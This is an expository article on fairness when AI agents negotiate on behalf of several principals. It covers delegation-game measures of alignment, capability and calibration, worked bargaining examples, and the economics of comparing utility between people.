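# Fairness among multiple principals in multi-agent delegation

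## People who delegate to agents, and what is divided between them

Fairness among multiple principals concerns the deals that AI systems make for people. A *principal* is the person or organisation that an *agent*, the AI system, acts for. When several principals' agents deal with one another, they may find an arrangement that leaves every principal better off but gives one of them most of the gain. The subject draws on game theory and bargaining theory, which study choices whose results depend on what others choose, and on social choice theory, which studies rules for combining many people's interests into one decision.

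Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an everyday case. The company set up a classified-ads market for 69 of its employees and had Claude, its language model, interview each of them about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and at what prices. Agents built on Claude then did all the trading without asking the employees to approve any deals. One employee's agent offered a folding bike, about ten years old and needing some repair, for around $75. Another employee's agent bid $55. The seller's agent proposed $65, and the buyer's agent accepted.

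Whether $65 was a good price for either person depends on the lowest price the seller would have accepted and the highest price the buyer would have paid. Suppose those limits were $35 and $95. At $65, each gains $30. At $90, the seller gains $55 and the buyer gains $5. The two gains add up to $60 at any price from $35 to $95.

Those gains are *payoffs*, numbers that measure how good an outcome is for one party. The *no-deal outcome*, which bargaining theory calls the disagreement point, is what each principal gets if the agents fail to agree. In the bike sale it is zero for both, since the seller keeps the bike and the buyer keeps the money. A buyer who had been offered a second bike elsewhere would have a better no-deal outcome, which can change the split. An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* when no principal can gain without another losing. Every price between $35 and $95 is Pareto-optimal,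 because lowering the price by a dollar moves that dollar from seller to buyer. Pareto optimality rules out a failed sale but doesn't determine which of those prices to choose.

A *welfare function* turns a list of individual payoffs into one score for the group. The simplest one adds up the payoffs. In the bike sale, that doesn't help set the price either, because the total is $60 however it is split.

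*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) formalizes this setting as a *delegation game*, D = (S, u, û). S is the set of possible outcomes, one for each combination of moves the agents can make. Only the agents move. The list u gives the agents' payoffs in each outcome, and û gives the principals' payoffs. The paper mostly measures welfare as the average payoff, w(s) = (1/n) Σ uᵢ(s), where n is the number of players. When n is fixed, the average ranks outcomes in the same order as the total.

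Their own example has two self-driving cars, each choosing between a motorway and a seafront road. A car scores 6 on the motorway and 2 on the seafront, but if both pick the same road, congestion lowers each car's score by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the seafront. Two cars on the motorway therefore score 3 each. If they take different roads, one scores 6 and the other 2, which gives the highest possible average, 4. So even in this example, the highest average requires an uneven split, and maximizing the average doesn't determine which car should take the seafront road.

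Those scores are the cars', and a passenger may prefer a scenic route that the car scores lower, so the model needs a second list of payoffs for the principals. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a market in which agents traded books on behalf of employees, measured this kind of gap. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books matched its person's ranking on 61% of pairs. Anthropic considered that surprisingly good for so short a conversation, and it may be, but a random ranking would match about half. Because an agent can do very well by its own ranking and still get a book its person doesn't want, the gains from a deal should be measured by the principals' payoffs.

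The terms "principal" and "agent" are also used in agency law, which concerns one human who acts for another under a duty of loyalty. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) uses that law to help determine who is liable when a shopping agent exceeds its authority, but cautions against treating software as equivalent to a human agent. It also discusses under-specification, a problem in both law and computer science: instructions never cover every case. The bike's buyer might have told the agent what to look for and how much to spend, but not how hard to bargain over the last ten dollars, which are part of what the two principals divide.

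Most language-model agents deal with a single human, the user, and serve the person they are talking to. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) argues that this description no longer fits when an agent talks to a counterparty and must stay loyal to a principal outside the conversation. Benchmarks that reward helpfulness to whoever is in the conversation then measure the wrong thing, since an agent buying a bike, for example, would help the seller by paying more.

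### One agent each, or one agent shared

A family planning a trip can delegate the job in two ways. Each member can have their own agent. In a scenario from *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026), three relatives' agents negotiate a five-day holiday, and one relative wants to camp while another wants a boutique hotel. Alternatively, the whole family can tell one assistant, a *shared agent*, what they want and let it draw up the plan.

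When each member of a group has their own agent, the agents bargain on their behalf over how to divide the gains. If the members share one agent, the division depends on how much the agent counts each person's wishes, and somebody has to decide that, openly or by default. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) makes the decision explicit by giving every user a priority weight, a number of zero or more that is set outside the agent. The agent must also follow hard rules. It may not satisfy a request at the expense of a conflicting one from a user with higher authority, and it may reveal private information only to users whom the policy authorises. Such a scheme settles much of who gets what before the agent acts.

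Both arrangements have a place in the scheme of Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, which sorts delegation by the number of humans and the number of AI systems, humans first:

- Single/single: one person with one assistant.
- Single/multi: one person, or one firm, with a whole set of agents.
- Multi/single: several people with one system between them, such as the family with its shared assistant.
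- Multi/multi: several people and several systems, such as the market in which the bike was on offer.

A "single human" in this scheme can be an institution, if it is organised and united enough for an AI system to treat it as one person. Critch and Krueger leave open when that condition holds. This matters for fairness because treating a company as one principal hides how gains are divided within it. For example, a purchasing agent may get its firm an excellent contract that does not benefit half the staff.

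Critch and Krueger were writing about the risk of human extinction, but part of their argument also applies to everyday delegation. They expected the single/single case not to last long, because outsiders will want a share in any powerful system and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators also have reason to sell copies, and other research groups have reason to build their own systems. Ordinary trade also moves delegation beyond the single/single case. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) describe agents as market participants that search, negotiate and transact for human principals, and a negotiation between two such agents is already multi/multi.

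Whether a setting has multiple principals depends on authority as well as numbers. Under the definition that Qian and colleagues wrote for their coordination protocol, agents are in a *multi-principal* setting if at least two independent principals have at least one agent each and no principal has authority over the others' agents. Ten agents working for ten departments of one firm don't meet this definition if a director has authority over all of them, because the director can settle any dispute by giving an order. In Qian and colleagues' example, one engineer's agent sets out to fix a login bug while another engineer's agent rewrites the same files. Neither engineer can overrule the other's agent, so the two engineers must agree, or must have agreed beforehand on a rule or an arbiter.

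Most of the theory assumes simpler arrangements than real cases involve. Sourbut and colleagues assume that each principal has exactly one agent and delegates to it completely, which they call a simplification. But two business partners might share an agent that bargains with a supplier's agent. The partners then face two questions, how to split with the supplier and how to split between themselves.

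### Four plans for Ana and Ben

For example, Ana and Ben want to rent a pottery studio that neither can afford alone. Their agents have to agree on one of four weekly timetables, labeled T, N, E and R. If the agents fail to agree, Ana and Ben get nothing.

| Plan | Ana's payoff | Ben's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 14 | 1 | 15 |
| N | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| E | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| R | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

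All four plans are Pareto-optimal. Ana's payoff falls and Ben's rises at every step from T down to R, so switching from any plan to another leaves one of them worse off. Only the no-deal outcome is not Pareto-optimal, since every plan gives both of them more. Tossing a coin between plans does not improve on them. Even odds on T and E would give Ana 10 on average and Ben 3.5, whereas N gives Ana 10 and Ben 4. This is because Ana loses more per point Ben gains with each step from T to R. She gives up 4 points for his first 3, then 4 for the next 2, then 5 for the last one.

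The same arithmetic explains the last column. Every step in Ben's favour takes more from Ana than it gives him, so the total shrinks from 15 to 8, and T scores highest under a welfare function that adds or averages payoffs. Under T, Ben gets 1 point out of 15, about 7% of the gain. He is still better off than with no studio, so an agent entirely loyal to him would have reason to accept T if it were the only offer.

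The table assumes that a point means the same for Ana as for Ben and that no money passes between them. Without the first assumption, the totals mean very little. Without the second, if Ana could transfer points one for one, she could take T and give Ben 6, leaving them with 8 and 7, which is better for both than E. The price of the bike worked this way, moving the gain around without shrinking it. Studio hours are worth different amounts to different people, so a fairer timetable may have a smaller total.

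*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that a system can perform almost perfectly, and be almost perfectly transparent, and still be misaligned because it pursues the goals of one group of principals at the expense of others. In that sense, plan T would be a failure of alignment. Sourbut and colleagues use a narrower term, individual alignment, which compares an agent's preferences with those of its own principal. Ana's agent is perfectly aliged in this sense if it ranks the four plans as she does, with T first, and Ben's agent is perfectly aligned if it ranks them as he does, with T last. The narrow sense is more useful for this subject because it lets us ask what happens to Ben when neither agent has let its principal down. The answer depends partly on calibration, meaning whether the agents' joint measure weights Ana and Ben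 in the same proportions as the measure used to judge their welfare.

### Two other things called fairness

In machine learning, "fairness" usually refers to how a model treats demographic groups, such as whether a lender's model turns down equally creditworthy applicants more often in one group than in another. Critch and Krueger mention this literature, including a method by Hardt and colleagues for adjusting a trained predictor to remove one precisely defined kind of discrimination. Fairness among principals is a separate matter. Plan T gives one of Ana and Ben fourteen times as much as the other, even if they are the same age, sex and background. A market could also give every demographic group the same average payoff while half of its individual deals were as lopsided as T.

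The other source of confusion is equal reward among the agents. Designers of multi-agent systems may want each agent to earn a similar score, for instance so that none of them stops contributing to a joint task. But in a delegation game, the agents' payoffs, u, can be equal while the payoffs of the people behind them, û, are not. Suppose the developer of both studio agents gives each one 10 points for closing any deal. Under plan T, each agent gets 10 points, while Ana gets 14 and Ben gets 1.

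## Why aligned and cooperative agents can still favour one principal

Suppose that Ana's agent and Ben's agent are both perfectly loyal, make no mistakes, and capture every joint gain when they negotiate. Sourbut and colleagues prove that these conditions don't guarantee that Ana and Ben will do as well, between them, as the four plans allow. Perfect agents are sure to reach a Pareto-optimal outcome, but all four studio plans are Pareto-optimal. Which plan the agents choose depends on how much weight their joint measure gives each principal, and that weight can change without either agent becoming less loyal.

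### Two games on one set of outcomes

A delegation game contains two games with the same moves: the agents' game, (S, u), and the principals' game, (S, û). For the two cars and their passengers, the payoffs are:

| Car 1 | Car 2 | Cars' scores | Cars' total | Passengers' payoffs | Passengers' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | Motorway | 3, 3 | 6 | 2, 3 | 5 |
| Motorway | Seafront | 6, 2 | 8 | 3, 3 | 6 |
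| Seafront | Motorway | 2, 6 | 8 | 4, 6 | 10 |
| Seafront | Seafront | 0, 0 | 0 | 3, 0 | 3 |

The table gives totals, which here are twice the averages in the paper's definitions.

Car 1 scores more on the motorway whatever car 2 does. It gets 3 rather than 2 if car 2 is also there, and 6 rather than 0 if car 2 isn't. The same holds for car 2, so if each car pursues its own score, both take the motorway. This is the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. The cars' scores total 6 when they could total 8, and the passengers' scores total 5 when they could total 10.

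Better cooperation between the cars would raise their total to 8, but two outcomes reach 8, one worth 10 to the passengers and the other worth 6. Cars that cooperate perfectly may therefore still choose the outcome that is worse for their passengers. The cause is misalignment, since passenger 1 likes the seafront and car 1 scores it low.

### Measuring alignment and capability

Payoffs have no natural scale, and any comparison of an agent's preferences with its principal's has to account for this. If you double all of an agent's payoffs, or add ten to each, the agent makes the same choices as before, including choices between gambles. Two different lists of payoffs can therefore represent the same preferences.

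Sourbut and colleagues therefore normalise each list before comparing it with another:

u_ν = (u − c) / m

The shift c centres the list, for example on its mean. The magnitude m measures how far the payoffs spread around that centre. After this step, two lists are identical exactly when the preferences are identical. *Individual alignment* is then

IAᵢ = 1 − ½ m(û_νᵢ − u_νᵢ),

which is 1 when agent i has the same preferences as its principal and 0 when it has the opposite preferences.

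The worked example subtracts the midpoint of each list's range from its entries, then divides by the magnitude, which is the largest distance from the midpoint. (The printed formula for the shift gives half the range, but the example's figures use the midpoint.) The midpoint is 3 for all four lists. In the order of the table, car 1's scores for the four outcomes become 0, 1, −⅓ and −1, and passenger 1's payoffs become −1, 0, 1 and 0. The largest gap between the two lists is 4/3, in the third outcome. Half of that is 2/3, so car 1's alignment with passenger 1 is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. Car 2's alignment with its own passenger is 5/6.

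Three more measures complete the set:

- *Individual capability* compares an agent's choice with its best and worst possible replies to what the others are doing. An agent that always makes its best reply scores 1.
- *Collective capability* compares what the agents achieve together with the worst equilibrium and the best possible average. If the two cars have no individual failings, a score of 0 ensures them only the equilibrium total of 6, a score of ½ ensures 7, and a score of 1 ensures 8.
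- *Collective alignment* compares the agents' preferences with one another. It measures how far each agent's normalised payoffs lie from the group's combined payoffs, and gives more weight to agents with larger magnitudes. The cars score 1/3, because each would like to have the motorway to itself.

The first two measures describe how the agents play, while both kinds of alignment are properties of the payoffs. This allows the four measures to vary independently. By the paper's Proposition 1, if any three are held fixed, there is still a game for each value of the fourth from 0 to 1.

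Alignment and individual capability are not enough to secure good outcomes for principals. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had defected. Perfectly aligned and individually capable agents would play it as their principals would, and Sourbut and colleagues build a version in which the principals lose almost everything they could have gained. They also build a series of games in which the agents' preferences become nearly identical, yet the loss at the only equilibrium is still almost total. Agents therefore also need the ability to cooperate. Proposition 3 covers the case in which they have it.

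### What perfect agents guarantee

Take agents whose individual and collective capabilities are all 1. By definition, they reach the highest average of their own payoffs. Now suppose that each is also perfectly aligned with its principal. Its payoff must then be its principal's payoff multiplied by some positive number, plus a constant:

uᵢ = aᵢ ûᵢ + bᵢ

The outcome the agents choose must be Pareto-optimal for the principals. If some other outcome gave one principal more and no principal less, it would also give one agent more and no agent less. The agents' average would then be higher, so they would have chosen that outcome instead.

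The multipliers aᵢ played no part in that argument except that they were positive. They matter as soon as one asks which Pareto-optimal outcome the agents choose, because an agent with a large multiplier contributes more to the agents' average. Sourbut and colleagues work with the reciprocal of the multiplier, the principal's magnitude divided by the agent's:

rᵢ = m̂ᵢ / mᵢ

Perfectly aligned agents that maximise the sum of their own payoffs therefore maximise Σ ûᵢ / rᵢ. If r is the same for every principal (perfect calibration), it factors out of the sum, so the agents choose the outcome with the highest total for the principals. If the ratios differ, the agents give more weight to principals with a smaller r.

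The paper begins by setting out five requirements for good measures, one of which is that fully capable and fully aligned agents should achieve the principals' maximum welfare. Proposition 3 is weaker, because it guarantees this only when the ratios are also equal.

In the two-car example, both cars have magnitude 3, passenger 1 has magnitude 1 and passenger 2 has magnitude 3. By the definition, r is 1/3 for passenger 1 and 1 for passenger 2. The paper's appendix gives these ratios the other way round, which reverses the conclusion about who benefits. If the cars kept their magnitudes but adopted their passengers' preferences, a point for passenger 1 would count three times as much as a point for passenger 2.

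According to the appendix, even fully aligned cars might not reach the passengers' best total, because the ratios are unequal. That is true in general, but this game doesn't illustrate it. Passenger 1's highest payoff, 4, and passenger 2's highest payoff, 6, occur in the same outcome, so aligned cars would choose it at any positive weights. Unequal ratios do harm only when the principals prefer different outcomes and the inequality is large enough to change the choice.

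### The bound in Theorem 1

Real agents will fall short on several measures at once. Theorem 1 puts a limit on how much the principals can lose as a result. With σ standing for the agents' strategies, it reads:

ŵ⋆ − ŵ(σ) ≤ (4K/n) Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r\*[(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w⋆ − w₀)] + remainder

The left side is the principals' *welfare regret*, the best average they could have had minus the average they get.

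The sum after the inequality sign is the loss from misalignment. Each agent's shortfall from perfect alignment is weighted by its principal's magnitude, so a misaligned agent does more damage when its principal has more at stake. The constant K depends on how one measures the distance between two lists of payoffs.

The term in square brackets is the agents' own regret, which is the average they could have reached by their own measure minus the average they are sure to reach. One part, w₀ − w_ε, comes from individual mistakes. Here w₀ is the agents' average in the worst equilibrium, and w_ε is the lower average they may get when they play that game imperfectly. The other part is the gain from cooperation that they miss, which shrinks to zero as collective capability, CC, approaches 1. The factor r\* converts the agents' points into the principals' points and can take any value between the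 smallest and largest individual ratios.

No single conversion rate is right when the ratios differ, and the remainder corrects for this:

remainder = (1/n) Σ (m̂ᵢ − r\*mᵢ)(u_νᵢ(ŝ⋆) − u_νᵢ(σ))

Here ŝ⋆ is the outcome with the best total for the principals. For each pair, the expression multiplies the error in the conversion rate by what the agent would gain or lose, in normalised points, if the group moved to ŝ⋆. Sourbut and colleagues describe it as accounting for collective misalignment and unequal ratios. It is zero when all the ratios are equal, given a suitable r\*. It is also zero when the agents all have the same preferences, because there is then no conflict to resolve by weighting.

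The theorem gives an upper limit on the principals' regret. If everything on the right side is small, their regret must be small too, but a large right side doesn't show that they have lost much. Because the left side is an average, the theorem doesn't measure how the principals' payoffs compare with one another.

### What the simulations tested

Sourbut and colleagues checked the bounds on randomly generated games. In the main experiment, they varied one measure at a time and held the others at 0.9. At each step, they generated 25 games with about ten outcomes each. The principals' average payoff rose with each of the four measures. Alignment mattered more than capability in this test, which they attribute to how easy it is to coordinate in small games. The pattern held in games with up to about 1,000 outcomes, although the bounds became looser.

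The experimenters drew every player's magnitude at random between 0.5 and 1.5. The ratios therefore varied from game to game along with everything else, so these games were not a test of calibration.

A further set of 100,000 simulated games isolates the effect. Each plot shows the principals' regret against the agents' regret and the total misalignment, with the players' ratios held fixed. In one plot, all four players had a ratio of 1. In others, one player's ratio was 1.4 or 2 while the rest stayed at 1. With uneven ratios, the principals still had some regret even when the agents were perfectly aligned and had none. This regret arises when a trade between two agents raises the agents' total but the same trade between their principals lowers the principals' total.

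This confirms that the remainder is not just an artifact of the algebra. It gives little indication of how large the problem is in practice, because randomly drawn payoffs may not resemble those in real markets or negotiations. The experiments also measure only the principals' average payoff, so a game in which one principal took nearly everything would count as a complete success if the total was as high as possible.

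### Four plans under different weights

The studio example shows both effects more clearly than the cars do, because Ana and Ben want different plans. Suppose that each agent is perfectly aligned and that together they maximise Ana's payoff plus *b* times Ben's payoff. The number b is Ben's weight, with Ana's fixed at 1. The plans then score as follows:

- T: 14 + b
- N: 10 + 4b
- E: 6 + 6b
- R: 1 + 7b

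N overtakes T when 3b exceeds 4, E overtakes N when 2b exceeds 4, and R overtakes E when b exceeds 5. So the agents choose T if Ben's weight is below 4/3, N if it is between 4/3 and 2, E if it is between 2 and 5, and R if it is above 5. At the thresholds themselves, two plans tie. Here is one weight from each range:

| Ben's weight | Score of T | Score of N | Score of E | Score of R | Agents choose |
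|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 14 | 12 | 8 | T |
| 1.5 | 15.5 | 16 | 15 | 11.5 | N |
| 3 | 17 | 22 | 24 | 22 | E |
| 6 | 20 | 34 | 42 | 43 | R |

Ben's agent ranks R first and T last in every row, so its individual alignment stays at 1. Both agents also remain fully capable and always reach the maximum of their joint measure. Multiplying the payoffs of Ben's agent by six does not change what that agent prefers, but it raises Ben's result from 1 point to 7 and lowers Ana's from 14 points to 1.

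Ana and Ben average 4 under plan R and 7.5 under T, so their welfare regret at a weight of 6 is 3.5. In Theorem 1's bound, the misalignment term and the agents' own regret are both zero, which leaves only the remainder. If r\* takes its smallest permitted value, 1/6, the remainder is about 5.4. The actual regret is well within this bound, and miscalibration accounts for all of the regret.

The analysis applies whether or not agents explicitly add up weighted payoffs. Some agents might do so. For example, if one developer scored its agent's outcomes from 0 to 10 and another from 0 to 100, a planning tool that added the two scores would favour the second developer's customers. But Sourbut and colleagues cite results in economics showing that, when lotteries between outcomes are allowed, every Pareto-optimal outcome maximises some weighted sum of payoffs, with weights of zero or more. If the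 two agents negotiate and settle on N, they have acted as if Ben's weight were between 4/3 and 2, even though neither used a weight. Sourbut and colleagues leave open how such trade-offs arise. Their examples are the principals' explicit instructions, exchange rates between goods, and the returns on different resources, and they note that any of these may be unfair.

Principals may also try to change the weights. Sourbut and colleagues don't examine how principals respond to one another's choice of agent, but *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) studies part of this question. In its model, each principal gives a report to a proxy that plays for them, so the principals are in effect playing a game of choosing reports. A proxy can't take some of the possible actions, whatever report it receives. The most a principal can gain by misreporting is therefore the difference between the payoff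 from an honest report and the payoff from the best action that any report could have led the proxy to take. Across 60,000 random games, that difference averaged 1.17, compared with 1.64 when honest reporting was measured against the best of all possible actions.

In the studio, therefore, calibration may not last. If the agents add up whatever payoffs Ana and Ben report, Ben can triple all of his figures and get E instead of T, which raises his true payoff from 1 to 6. Ana can then restore T by tripling hers. Both still rank the plans truthfully, so checking only their rankings would not reveal the exaggeration.

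### Perfectly calibrated, and still 14 to 1

The natural remedy for miscalibration is to make the ratios equal. In the studio, that means giving Ana and Ben the same weight. The agents then choose T, which has the highest total, 15. The principals' welfare regret and every term in Theorem 1 are zero, but Ana gets 14 points and Ben gets 1.

Sourbut and colleagues call the equal-ratio condition a "fairness" condition (their quotation marks). It is fair in one sense, since a point counts the same whoever receives it. But even if Ana's points and Ben's are the same size, as the table assumes, calibration only ensures that the agents' joint measure agrees with the measure used to judge the principals' welfare. If that measure is a total, calibrated agents will be indifferent to how the total is divided.

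The paper presents the average as a convenient choice on which its concepts do not depend heavily. That seems right for alignment and capability, but calibration is more sensitive to the choice because the proof of Proposition 3 relies on how sums behave. For example, adding a constant to one agent's payoffs never changes which outcome has the highest sum, but it can change which agent is worst off. A designer who judged outcomes by maximin or the Nash criterion would need a different condition for the agents' measure to match the principals'.

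Adjusting the weights can produce a fair division in a particular case, but the same weights won't work generally, because a weight doesn't set the share each principal receives. Giving Ben a weight of 3 produces E, with 6 points each. In the bike sale, however, every price from $35 to $95 scores the same at equal weights, and raising the buyer's weight to 1.01 makes $35 the best price, which gives the buyer the entire gain. To choose weights that give a fair result, someone must already know the available outcomes and which of them is fair.

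### Does fairness reduce to alignment?

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) distinguish "vertical" coordination, between an agent and one clear principal, from "horizontal" coordination, between several principals whose preferences should all count. Alignment research deals mainly with vertical coordination, and cooperation research with horizontal coordination. Fairness might not seem to be a third requirement, because there is a serious case for placing it under either heading.

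The case for alignment starts from the fact that people often care how a deal treats the other side. If Ana would feel bad about taking T, then T isn't really worth 14 to her, and an agent that believes it is has misunderstood its principal. Suppose that Ana and Ben each lose 0.2 points for every point of difference between their original payoffs. The plans then look like this:

| Plan | Difference | Ana, adjusted | Ben, adjusted | Total |
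|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 13 | 11.4 | −1.6 | 9.8 |
| N | 6 | 8.8 | 2.8 | 11.6 |
| E | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| R | 6 | −0.2 | 5.8 | 5.6 |

Equally weighted agents that are aligned with these fuller preferences choose E. A small loss is enough to produce this result. Any loss above 1/6 of a point for both principals gives E the highest total, and any loss above 1/14 of a point rules out T. Ana doesn't have to prefer the equal plan, and in the table she still ranks T first.

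So alignment can produce a good deal of fairness when the principals dislike inequality, and an agent that ignored that preference would be a bad agent. But Ben's share then depends on feelings that he and Ana may not have. If neither of them minds inequality, the agents go back to T. If Ana enjoys having more than Ben, perfect alignment with her strengthens the case for T. And if Ben has learned to expect little and doesn't resent it, he receives less than he would if he did. On most accounts of fairness, Ben's claim to the studio would be the same in each case. Calibration is also still necessary when the principals are fair-minded, because with the adjusted payoffs the agents choose N rather than E if Ben's weight falls from 1 to 0.8.

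*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* uses "principal" broadly to include anyone an AI system affects, as well as the user or company it acts for. Alignment is then a multi-agent problem from the start because there are many principals, and an agent that disregards Ben is misaligned whatever Ana thinks. Alignment can be defined this way, but it then requires a rule for what to do when the principals' interests conflict. That rule is the fairness requirement, and it is no easier to satisfy as part of alignment.

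*Post-AGI Economies* (2026) develops a version of the narrower notion, individual alignment, within welfare economics. It assigns each AI delegate to the person or other entity whose welfare it serves, and measures the gap between what the delegate pursues and what that principal's welfare requires. If one delegate hands work to another, the gap is still measured against the ultimate principal's welfare. The paper's standard of efficiency is the same as ordinary Pareto optimality if rights don't vary between the alternatives and no AI system counts as having welfare of its own. All four studio plans meet that standard, so closing every such gap would not determine which plan to choose.

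Some experimental work also suggests that fairness depends on more than how well each agent behaves. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) had language-model agents negotiate how to allocate resources. Agents with complementary biases made poor allocations individually, but structured debate between them produced a fairer outcome than either achieved alone. Agents aligned with an ethical framework did not consistently optimise for it. This is only indirect evidence about principals, since the study concerns fairness between groups defined by attributes such as race, gender and age, and its agents were aligned with an ethical framework rather than a person. It does show that negotiation can change how fair an allocation is while the agents' individual dispositions stay the same.

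### Does fairness reduce to cooperation?

The argument that cooperation already covers fairness is more practical. People reject deals they consider unfair, so agents that want the joint gains have to offer terms the other side will accept. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of pandemic preparedness. All countries would benefit from investing in vaccines and disease surveillance, but their expected harm and ability to pay differ and are hard to estimate. To get the benefits, they may need to understand each other well enough to agree on a "fair (enough) division" of the investment. On this view, an agent that proposes lopsided terms and ends up with nothing has failed at cooperation, and we don't need a separate concept of fairness to criticise it.

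The adjusted table for Ana and Ben supports this up to a point. If Ben dislikes inequality that much, T is worth −1.6 to him, which is worse than no deal, so his agent should refuse it. If Ana's agent foresees the refusal, it has to offer Ben something better. Its best remaining offer is N, which gives Ben 4 of the original 14 points, and he accepts because that is better than no deal. The threat of refusal therefore secures a division just fair enough for Ben to accept, which can be far from equal. If Ben cares only about his own studio time, the threat secures nothing, because even T is better for him than no deal.

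*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) offers stronger support for the cooperative view. In an ordinary dictator game, one player decides whether to take or share and the other has no say. In this version, players can see each other's strategies, and each pair plays twice so that both get a turn as dictator. This visibility can make it worthwhile to treat a player well even when that player has no say in the current round. A strategy that takes from everyone never earns more than one that takes selectively, and it sometimes earns less. Rational self-interest therefore favours conditional cooperation: sharing by default and taking only from defectors and from players who subsidise defectors.

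Two features of the dictator game limit how far its result applies to the studio. First, the players exchange roles, so a player who takes from the other can expect the other to do the same later. Ben may never have comparable power over Ana. More importantly, sharing always increases the total payoff in the dictator game, so the generous choice is also the efficient one. In the studio, moving from T towards E reduces the total from 15 to 12. An argument that self-interested agents will learn not to waste joint gains therefore doesn't show that they will give up some of those gains for a more even division.

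Formal measures of cooperation tend to have the same gap. *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (2025) proposes judging an AI agent by its partner's results rather than its own. This doesn't guarantee fair treatment, because the benchmark is what the partner would receive in the Pareto-optimal equilibrium that is *worst* for the partner. Suppose that Ana's and Ben's agents each name a plan, and get the studio only if they name the same one. Each of the four plans is then an equilibrium, because an agent that switches alone loses the deal. The worst for Ben is T, so Ana's agent fully meets the standard once it gets him 1 point. The standard penalises an agent that fails to cooperate at all, as intended, but it isn't designed to choose among successful agreements.

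When the agents are weighted equally, Sourbut and colleagues' measure even scores the lopsided plan higher. Collective capability rises with the agents' average payoff, so a pair that settles on T scores the maximum, and a pair that settles on E scores less because it gives up 3 points. If fairness were part of cooperation in this sense, the pair that divided the studio equally would have to count as less fair.

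Cooperation, like alignment, can be redefined to include fairness, but keeping the two concepts separate is useful in practice because the abilities agents need for cooperation can also serve one side. Dafoe and colleagues warn that cooperative skill can help some parties exclude others, and that some cooperative capabilities are closely related to coercive ones. For example, the ability to make a binding promise lets Ana's agent assure Ben's that she will keep to the timetable. It also lets her agent commit to accepting T or nothing, and if Ben's agent believes this, the best it can do for him is take the 1 point.

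## Putting different principals' gains on one scale

The studio table counted a point as worth the same to Ana as to Ben, but the way people's payoffs are measured can't establish that it is.

To find out how Ana values plan N, her assistant could offer her a choice between N for certain and a gamble that gives her T, her favourite plan, with probability p and no studio otherwise. If she has no preference between the two when p is 5/7, then N's value is 5/7 of the way from no studio to T. If the assistant sets no studio at 0 and T at 14, N is worth 10. It could just as well have chosen 100 and 142, which would put N at 130, because multiplying all the payoffs by the same positive number or adding the same amount to each doesn't change the preferences they describe.

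Ben's assistant can question him in the same way and learn that N is worth 4/7 of his favourite plan, R. Neither interview includes a question about the other person, so "Ana gained more than Ben" doesn't follow from the two lists. It needs a further assumption about how the units compare. (Normalising an agent's payoffs to measure its alignment avoids this problem, because it compares the agent only with its own principal.)

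The no-deal outcome provides a natural zero for measuring gains, but it leaves each person's unit open. With the original payoffs, T has the highest total. E is best by maximin, since it gives the worse-off person 6, and N is best by the Nash criterion, with a product of 40. Here are the same plans with Ben's payoffs multiplied by 3, which describes his preferences just as well:

| Plan | Ana | Ben | Total | Smaller payoff | Product |
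|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 14 | 3 | 17 | 3 | 42 |
| N | 10 | 12 | 22 | 10 | 120 |
| E | 6 | 18 | 24 | 6 | 108 |
| R | 1 | 21 | 22 | 1 | 21 |

The plan with the highest total changes from T to E, and the maximin choice changes from E to N. The Nash choice stays N because tripling Ben's payoffs triples every product. This makes the Nash criterion useful when nobody knows how the units compare, but it also means that the choice would be N even if Ben truly benefited three times as much from each plan as the first table showed.

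The choice of zero point also matters. Suppose a point is the same size for both, but Ben is 20 points better off than Ana before they rent anything. Applied to how well off they are overall, maximin chooses T, the best plan for Ana, because she is worse off than Ben under every plan. Applied to gains alone, it chooses E.

### Robbins's doubt and Harsanyi's reply

Economists once freely compared different people's gains and losses. A common argument for redistribution was that people value an extra pound less the more they have, so moving money from rich to poor raises total satisfaction. Arthur Pigou, in *The Economics of Welfare* (first published in 1920), thought the rich would lose even less than this suggests, because much of their satisfaction comes from being richer than others, and they keep that part if all rich people lose income together.

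Robbins (1932), in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, accepted that a person may value each extra pound less than the last, but denied that this lets us compare one person's satisfaction with another's. We can find out whether A prefers one thing to another by asking A or watching A choose. But asking A and B won't settle whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than B gets from £2,000, because each may claim to get more and neither can observe the other's mind. Robbins therefore called the comparison "essentially normative".

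He was still willing to assume that people have an equal capacity for satisfaction, because this was convenient, and objected only to presenting the assumption as a scientific result. An article in Mises Wire notes that his 1938 paper doesn't dismiss comparisons of satisfaction between people as meaningless. Many economists nevertheless rejected such comparisons. As Sen (1999) recounts in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, welfare economists from the 1940s on largely asked only whether a change makes everyone better off, a test that rules out none of the four studio plans.

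Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, starts with the example of deciding which friend should get a concert ticket you can't use. You would probably consider who would enjoy it most. He describes such a judgement as an estimate of a function V(A, R), where A is a person's situation and R is everything about their upbringing, experience and biology that explains their tastes. V is the same for everybody, so if we knew it we could compare Ana's satisfaction with Ben's. We have only a poor estimate of V, especially for people whose background is unlike our own, but Harsanyi argues that our comparisons are still meaningful even when they are wrong. He concedes that we may be unable to make some comparisons, such as how much other people enjoy an obscure form of abstract art.

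This is a good answer to the claim that comparisons have no meaning, but a weaker answer to Robbins's question about evidence. V's estimates can compare people only if V is common to everyone, and observing people's choices can't confirm that it is. On either view, the data an agent designer has about Ana's and Ben's preferences don't contain the exchange rate between their points, so somebody has to supply it. Harsanyi, though, would expect further facts about the two people to improve that rate.

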